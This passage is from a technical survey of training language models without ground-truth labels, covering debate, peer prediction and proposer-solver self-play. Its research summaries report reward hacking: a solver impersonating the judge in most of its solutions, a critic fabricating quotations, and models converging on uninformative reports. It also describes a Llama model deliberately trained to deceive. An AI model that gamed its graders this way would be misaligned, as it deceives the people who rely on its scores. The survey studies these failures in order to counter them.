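In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

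Where debate helped, it lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. This kind of improvement is more valuable for training because, on hard problems, even a small rate of false acceptance can fill the rewarded outputs with wrong answers.

People seem to benefit from debate too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about little-known technologies, before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single model arguing for one side produced no gain. Accuracy started low because the study deliberately included many people who held a false belief, and the final 57.6% is not far above guessing. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote gave better results, with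 accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance.

None of these experiments trained the debaters. Training is a much harder test of the judge, because the debaters can learn what persuades it. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training a lone advocate to persuade the judge did not help.

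*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the most thorough training experiment so far. It trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The model wrote a solution as solver and attacked it as critic. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The experiment used the correct answers only to measure the results.

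Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered 45% of the gap between judge-only training and training on true answers. Avoiding the decline matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without true answers would not know when to stop training.

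The critic did not become honest; although it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, it was rewarded for defeating them, and over time it almost stopped conceding. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won nearly every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers impose a similar constraint. With an even weaker judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply kept that judge accurate for longer.

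Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training also made solutions more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A solver can evidently improve even when the critic's arguments are bad. It is unknown whether this carries over to tasks without a definite answer, such as writing an essay, where the critic has no equivalent of a wrong digit to point to.

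### Paying judges to predict one another

A judge may also be careless or dishonest, and peer prediction addresses this problem when nobody can compare the judge's report with the truth. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes a scheme that pays product reviewers according to how well one reviewer's report predicts another's.

Their numbers also apply to two judges who read the same answer separately. Half of all answers are good. A good answer makes a favourable impression on a judge 85% of the time, and a bad answer does so 45% of the time. By Bayes' rule, if one judge has a favourable impression, there is a 0.712 probability that the other does too. If the first judge's impression is unfavourable, the probability that the other's is favourable is 0.536.

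The software takes the first judge's report, looks up the matching probabilities and pays the logarithm of the probability of what the second judge actually reported. If the second judge is honest, the first can expect these average payments:

| First judge's impression | Reports "favourable" | Reports "unfavourable" |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Unfavourable | −0.76 | −0.69 |

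Honest reporting earns the highest payment in both rows, and adding a constant can make all the payments positive. Rewarding agreement alone would not work, because a judge with an unfavourable impression still thinks the other judge's impression is probably favourable, and so would earn more by reporting a favourable one.

Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but there are others. If both judges always report "favourable" without reading anything, each receives $\log 0.712=-0.34$, compared with an average of −0.63 for honesty. If only one judge switches to "unfavourable", that judge gets −0.62, so this is also an equilibrium. Two models trained on this reward could learn to do the same, much as majority-vote training can produce a model that answers "1" to every question.

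*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) gives high scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 35% of people name Canberra as Australia's capital and 65% name Sydney, but the average prediction was 20% for Canberra and 80% for Sydney. Canberra is more common than predicted, so it scores $\log(0.35/0.20)=0.56$, while Sydney scores −0.21. The method can therefore favor a correct minority who know that most people disagree with them, whereas a majority vote would choose Sydney.

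Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and small "expert" models estimate how likely each answer is. The score of answer $A_s$ is

$$S_s=\sum_t\sum_j\log\frac{P_j(A_t\mid A_s)}{P_j(A_t)}$$

where $P_j(A_t)$ is the probability that expert $j$ gives to answer $A_t$, and $P_j(A_t\mid A_s)$ is the same after it has read $A_s$. An answer scores well if it helps the experts predict the other answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the best-paying equilibrium when everyone starts from the same beliefs. When beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the pool of models is large and varied enough.

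Dividing by $P_j(A_t)$ removes the advantage of empty reports, provided the expert learns to expect them. If everyone always reports "favourable" and the expert predicts this with certainty, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0, whereas honest reports in the two-judge example score 0.015 on average. If the expert still expects 65% favourable reports, the empty report scores 0.09, which is higher than honest reporting.

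Qiu and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been deliberately trained to deceive. They ranked answers by peer-prediction score and used DPO to favour the high-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary grader of that size did worse. When they compared the two methods for evaluating models, ordinary graders did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew.

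Restoring a model's truthfulness is easier than getting it to produce an answer it never had. The method also relies on answers agreeing because they are true. Models trained on similar text share misconceptions, and a shared misconception predicts other models' answers as well as a true answer does.

### What each method needs instead of ground truth

| Method | What it needs | How it fails otherwise |
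|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | labels whose errors the student does not easily learn | the student copies the supervisor's mistakes |
| Internal coherence maximisation | a wanted concept that is also the most prominent one | the labels are consistent but about something else |
| Debate | flaws that a critic can find and the judge can check | the more persuasive side wins |
| Peer prediction | separate impressions that agree because of the truth | shared errors or empty reports pay |

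*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes both ICM and debate as ways of finding the behaviours that are jointly most probable under the pretrained model. On that view, pretraining supplies most of the information, and these methods elicit it. This description fits ICM well, but it fits debate less well when the judge checks a calculation, because the calculation can show that an answer is wrong even if the pretrained model assigns it high probability.

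## Models that set their own problems

A vote, a judge or a proof checker can score answers, but these methods still need a source of questions. In proposer-solver self-play, one copy of a model writes problems and another copy tries to solve them. The proposer's reward depends on how hard the problems are for the solver, so the problems can get harder as the solver improves. These systems differ mainly in how they determine which solutions are right.

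### Why the proposer aims for middling difficulty

A solver learns nothing from a problem it always gets right or always gets wrong, because every attempt earns the same reward. If it gets a problem right half the time, each result is uncertain and provides a full bit of information, as in a game of Go against an equal opponent.

Two influential systems turn this idea into a reward for the proposer that depends on the solver's success rate, $p$. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses $1-2\lvert p-0.5\rvert$, which is highest at $p=0.5$, because the variance of a pass/fail reward, $p(1-p)$, is largest there. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses $1-p$, but gives no reward if the solver always fails or always succeeds.

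| Solver's success rate | Bits from one attempt | Proposer's reward in R-Zero | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's reward favours much harder problems, but the number of attempts limits how hard. If the solver tries each problem eight times, it will often fail all eight attempts at a very hard problem, and the proposer then gets no reward. The average reward is therefore highest when the solver's true success rate is about 26%.

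Both rewards favor problems of middling difficulty, even when the solver can learn nothing from them. For example, a problem might ask for the output of a program that scrambles its input thoroughly and prints the last bit of the result. A solver that can't follow the scrambling still guesses right half the time, so R-Zero's formula gives the problem the full reward of 1. An ambiguous question can also earn the full reward if half the solver's answers follow one reading and half follow the other.

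### Answers that a computer works out

Absolute Zero avoids ambiguity by using only problems about short Python programs. Suppose the program doubles each number in a list and adds up the results, the input is [1, 2, 3] and the output is 12. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces 12, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. [6] is also a correct answer to the second task, because the software runs the program on the solver's input and compares only the outputs. For the third task, the software tests the solver's program on examples the solver hasn't seen.

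The proposer doesn't need to know the answers, because it writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output. The software discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The last check removes programs whose output varies at random, but the scrambling program would pass it.

One model both sets the problems and solves them, and it learns from both tasks. In the main experiments, it started with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The table compares the average of its coding and mathematics scores with the same average for models that other researchers trained on curated mathematics problems.

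| Starting model | Training problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | its own | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 curated | 39.8 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated | 39.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | its own | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | its own | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | curated | 16.0 | 20.5 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their best model beats the previous best of its size by 1.8 points, but the two models started from different versions of Qwen. When models started from the same version, training on self-written problems worked about as well as training on a small curated set and somewhat worse than training on a large one. That is still a strong result for a model that practised on no mathematics problems. Random rewards can also raise Qwen 2.5's scores, and the comparison doesn't include a run with them, so some of the gain may come from behaviour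 the model already had.

Training the proposer accounted for only 1.4 points of the seven-point gain. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the model for problems and trained it only as a solver, its average score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained it in both roles. Most of the gain therefore came from practice on checkable programs.

### Answers that the solver votes on

R-Zero applies the same idea to mathematics questions in ordinary language, where running a program doesn't settle the answer. It uses two separate models that start from the same base model:

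1. The proposer trains on the reward that peaks at 0.5. Since nobody knows the right answer, $p$ is the share of the solver's ten answers that agree with the most common one.
2. It then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each ten times.
3. Software keeps a question if between three and seven of the answers agree with the most common one, which becomes the label.
4. The solver trains on these labels, and the next round begins.

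A penalty for similar questions stops the proposer from writing one good question over and over.

Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9. With questions from an untrained proposer it reached 45.0, so training the proposer helped more here than in Absolute Zero. Huang and colleagues then checked the labels against answers from two stronger models. The scores in the last column come from a separate analysis and differ slightly from the main result.

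| Round | Labels that match GPT-4o | Labels that match Gemini | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two columns differ by up to 14 points, so neither is a precise measure of the truth, but both fall steadily. This decline is hard to avoid because the design rewards the proposer most when the solver's answers are split, which is when a vote is least reliable. Discarding questions with fewer than three matching answers removes some of the worst labels, but a question with two popular answers easily passes this filter.

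Wrong labels don't fully explain the collapse in round 4. A 0.6-billion-parameter model started to decline when 71% of its labels were still right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until round 3, when about half of its labels were wrong. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its biases. The larger model's gains despite so many wrong labels also suggest that the training partly reinforced general habits, as in the majority-vote experiments on fixed questions.

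Using separate models to write and solve the questions seems to help. When one model did both, its score peaked after the first round, and only 33% of its labels were right by the third.

### Tasks without a single right answer

Voting on the final answer does not work for essays or advice. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an existing reward model to score the answers. One copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct acts as both the proposer, which writes the problems, and the solver, which answers them. The solver is trained to raise the score, and the proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score, so the game is zero-sum.

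This proposer gets the same reward for a low score whether the request is hard, impossible or nonsensical. After 1,000 training steps, it was asking for a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank. Some runs ended in nonsense, and with an older reward model the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not they asked for code. Kuba and colleagues therefore had a frozen copy of the model rate each exchange from 0 to 7, partly on whether the request was clear, and added the rating to the rewards of both the proposer and the solver. The game was then no longer zero-sum, and training became much more stable.

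GPT-4o compared the trained models with the original on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chatbots. Two equally good models would each win a third of the comparisons and tie on the rest. The model trained by self-play won 40.6%, and the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, a collection of human-readable instructions, won 40.9%. Adding self-play after the Alpaca training raised the win rate to 43.1%, though the model got worse at some typical chatbot requests. These gains are modest. Self-play needed no data for the questions, but it relied on a reward model that had learned what a good answer looks like from earlier preference data.

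*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) brings in new information through a document hidden from the solver. The document might be a Wikipedia article about a lighthouse that engineers moved inland because of erosion. The proposer reads the article and asks for an account of the lighthouse's history. A frozen copy of the starting model also reads it and writes a rubric, with a criterion such as "explains that erosion forced the move". The solver sees only the question and has to search for the facts. The frozen copy then marks the solver's answer against the rubric.

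The proposer's reward is highest when the solver meets half the criteria. Two checks require the question to name things clearly and to depend on the document. Without them, the proposer's questions became increasingly generic. A length penalty counters the grader's known tendency to favour long answers.

Kwan and colleagues compared three rounds of this method with training on about 9,000 curated prompts, many of them with rubrics from much stronger models. Both methods used the same frozen grader during training. Other models scored the results.

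| Model | Open-ended: before | Curated prompts | SCOPE | Short factual questions: before | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 45.9 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 54.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

Wikipedia supplies the facts that the rubrics test, although Kwan and colleagues call the method data-free. Using Wikipedia is a strength because the score then depends partly on something outside the model, but it also limits the method to questions whose answers somebody has already written down. Some of the improvement comes from better use of the search tool, which would explain the large gains on short factual questions. Kwan and colleagues found that rubric quality limited the method more than marking did.

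A frozen judge can't reward improvements that it doesn't recognise. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, therefore train the judge together with the proposer and the solver. Letting the judge label its own training data would only reinforce its opinions, so they use pairs of answers whose order should follow from how the models produced them:

- The solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's answer to the same question, because only the solver has practised answering.
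- An answer assembled from smaller subproblems counts as better than the solver's answer in one go, because each subproblem is easier.

The judge trains on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, as an ordinary reward model does. Chu and colleagues report that the system beat competing methods by an average of 4.2 points on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on three without. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the competing methods, including R-Zero, got worse after two.

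Ten rounds is a clear advance, but the answer ranked higher in a pair is usually, not always, the better one. If the solver has learned a trick that earns undeserved high scores from the judge, the first rule labels the trick as the better answer and trains the judge to score it even higher. If assembled answers tend to be longer, the second rule may train the judge to give longer answers higher scores. The judge also starts as a published reward model with 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't start from zero data.

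### Pretraining on the output of programs

All these systems start from a model already trained on a large amount of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two small models, a generator and a learner, from random parameters. The generator writes programs, a computer runs them, and the learner is trained to predict the output byte by byte with the usual cross-entropy loss.

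The programs use a variant of Brainfuck, a minimal language that can in principle express any computation. Its instructions move along a tape of numbers, add or subtract 1, repeat a block, and read or print a byte. For example, the program `+[.++]` sets a cell to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, so its output begins 1, 3, 5, 7. When the learner is given 1, 3, 5, the target for next-token prediction is 7, which the software gets by running the program, without any human text.

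Nearly any program provides targets, so the problem is to find programs worth learning from. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict, as some earlier self-play work had done. But the programming language has an instruction that reads random bytes, and the output of a program that prints them is as hard to predict as possible. No amount of training makes such output easier to predict, so the generator could keep earning this reward without helping the learner improve.

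They reward learning progress instead. Let $\theta_e$ be the learner's parameters in round $e$, and $\theta_{e/2}$ its parameters halfway through training so far. For a program with output $y$, the reward is

$$r=\Big|\big\langle \nabla_\theta L(y;\theta_e),\; P_e\odot(\theta_{e/2}-\theta_e)\big\rangle\Big|$$

The first part is the gradient of the loss on this output. The second is the learner's recent movement, and $P_e$ rescales each parameter in the way the training software does. Leaving out $P_e$ and the absolute value, the product estimates how much the recent movement has reduced the loss on $y$. Suppose the learner has two parameters and $\theta_{e/2}-\theta_e=(0.4,\,0)$:

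| Output | Gradient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.004 |
| Random bytes | (0.02, −0.90) | 0.008 |
| Extends a pattern the learner is picking up | (0.50, 0.10) | 0.2 |

Random bytes produce a large gradient, but it doesn't point in the direction the learner's parameters have been moving. Gradients from regularities that many programs share add up over thousands of steps, while those from random bytes mostly cancel.

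By round 512, the generator had written programs for Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. A search of 164 million randomly written programs found none of these. Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on natural data, with no training on it. The loss followed

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and $E$ is a floor that more computation can't lower. For web text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the gap to the floor. Speech, images, music and computer code gave similar curves. Training on randomly written programs improved far more slowly. Training on the output of random grammars worked better for text and code, but worse for images and sound.

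These exponents are close to those from ordinary training on natural data, and often higher. The models still aren't comparable, because an exponent measures how fast loss approaches its floor, and the floor should be higher here. A model that has never seen English can learn repetition and nesting from programs, but it can't learn the capital of Australia from them. In a comparison of rewards at one million parameters, the self-play model needed 5.34 bits per byte of web text, while blind guessing would need 8.

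The same comparison suggests that the reward may matter less than it seems. When Cowsik and colleagues shuffled the rewards among programs, so that a reward carried no information about its program, the loss on text was 5.96, compared with 7.75 for random programs without a trained generator. About three quarters of the improvement on text therefore came without a meaningful reward, perhaps because the system also replays and mutates old programs. On images, the share was about a third.

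Cowsik and colleagues used natural data only to choose settings such as the learning rate and batch size, by comparing the loss on web text and DNA. Picking one of 1,000 settings conveys at most 10 bits, far too little to teach a model English. But this tuning makes the text and DNA results slightly weaker evidence than those on images and music.

The largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so nobody knows whether the trend continues at a useful size. Self-play could plausibly already help prepare models for training on natural data. When Cowsik and colleagues trained models on audio, one that started from self-play needed 320 million tokens to converge, compared with 496 million for one that started from random parameters. However, its advantage in loss had mostly disappeared by the end of training, and the comparison does not count the compute used for self-play.

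### Can a closed loop keep learning?

R-Zero peaked after three rounds, and many similar systems stall early. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu and colleagues argue that these systems produce more data without giving the model more to learn. Writing questions, solving them and judging the solutions all transform what is already in the model's parameters. By Shannon's theory, such transformations can't add information about the outside world.

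Models that set their own problems can still make information usable. A reader with unlimited time could work out the prime factors of 8,633, but a reader who can't factor numbers learns something from being told that they are 89 and 97. A proposer can therefore multiply two primes and give the solver the harder task of recovering them from the product. AlphaZero is a larger example. The rules of chess fit in a short program, but the network needed millions of games of self-play to learn what they imply.

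What counts as learnable therefore depends on the learner. To measure it, Liu and colleagues use a recent quantity called epiplexity. Among all models $P$ that fit within a given size and amount of computation, find the one that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big]$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the model's own description and the second term is the cost of encoding the data $X$ with it. The epiplexity is $|P|$ for that best model. Repetitive data need only a tiny model. Random data also get a tiny model, because a bigger one wouldn't predict them any better. Only data with structure within the learner's reach repay a large one. In practice, Liu and colleagues estimate the quantity by adding up how much the loss on each token falls between first sight and the end of training. A token that costs 5 bits at first and 2 bits later contributes 3.

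Liu and colleagues ran Absolute Zero's self-play on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for nine rounds. On the task of writing programs from examples, both the proposer's and the solver's rewards rose, while the estimated epiplexity rose from 76,000 bits to 459,000, fell to 77,000 and rose again to 474,000. On the task of finding an input, the solver's reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94 and the proposer's fell, as one would expect if the problems had become too easy. They conclude that rewards can rise even when the self-play loop has stopped producing anything new to learn.

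The conclusion is plausible, but these measurements are weak evidence for it. The estimates jump between two levels, with almost none in between. The method reports the value from the pass through the data that gives the shortest total description, so a small change in the data might change which pass it selects and cause these jumps. Liu and colleagues warn that few people have validated the measure and that learnable structure need not be useful for any task.

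They propose three changes:

- Update the proposer and verifier whenever the solver improves, so that the problems and the marking keep up with it.
- Give the model more parameters or more time to reason as the data become richer.
- Let the system look for outside material that addresses its current weaknesses.

Their experiments diagnose the problem but don't test these remedies, though some later systems use similar ones. J-Zero updates its judge and lasts ten rounds with models of fixed size, which supports the first proposal and suggests that the models don't always need to grow. SCOPE uses outside documents and was still improving on average after three rounds, which is too few to rule out a plateau. In the pretraining experiment, fresh learners found more epiplexity in programs from later generators and also predicted natural data better. This is consistent with the central claim that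 useful self-play needs a growing supply of learnable structure, but it also shows that computation alone can provide one for a while.

A good supply of problems doesn't guarantee that training on them will improve the model, either. *Selection Is Not Learning* reports that 60 of 96 updates on verified tasks produced no gain. A problem that the solver gets right half the time produces large advantages, but the update may reinforce something that helps only with that problem. A proposer can't detect this if its reward depends only on the solver's success rate before the update. Cowsik and colleagues come closer by basing the reward on what the learner has recently managed to learn, but that is still a prediction made before the update.
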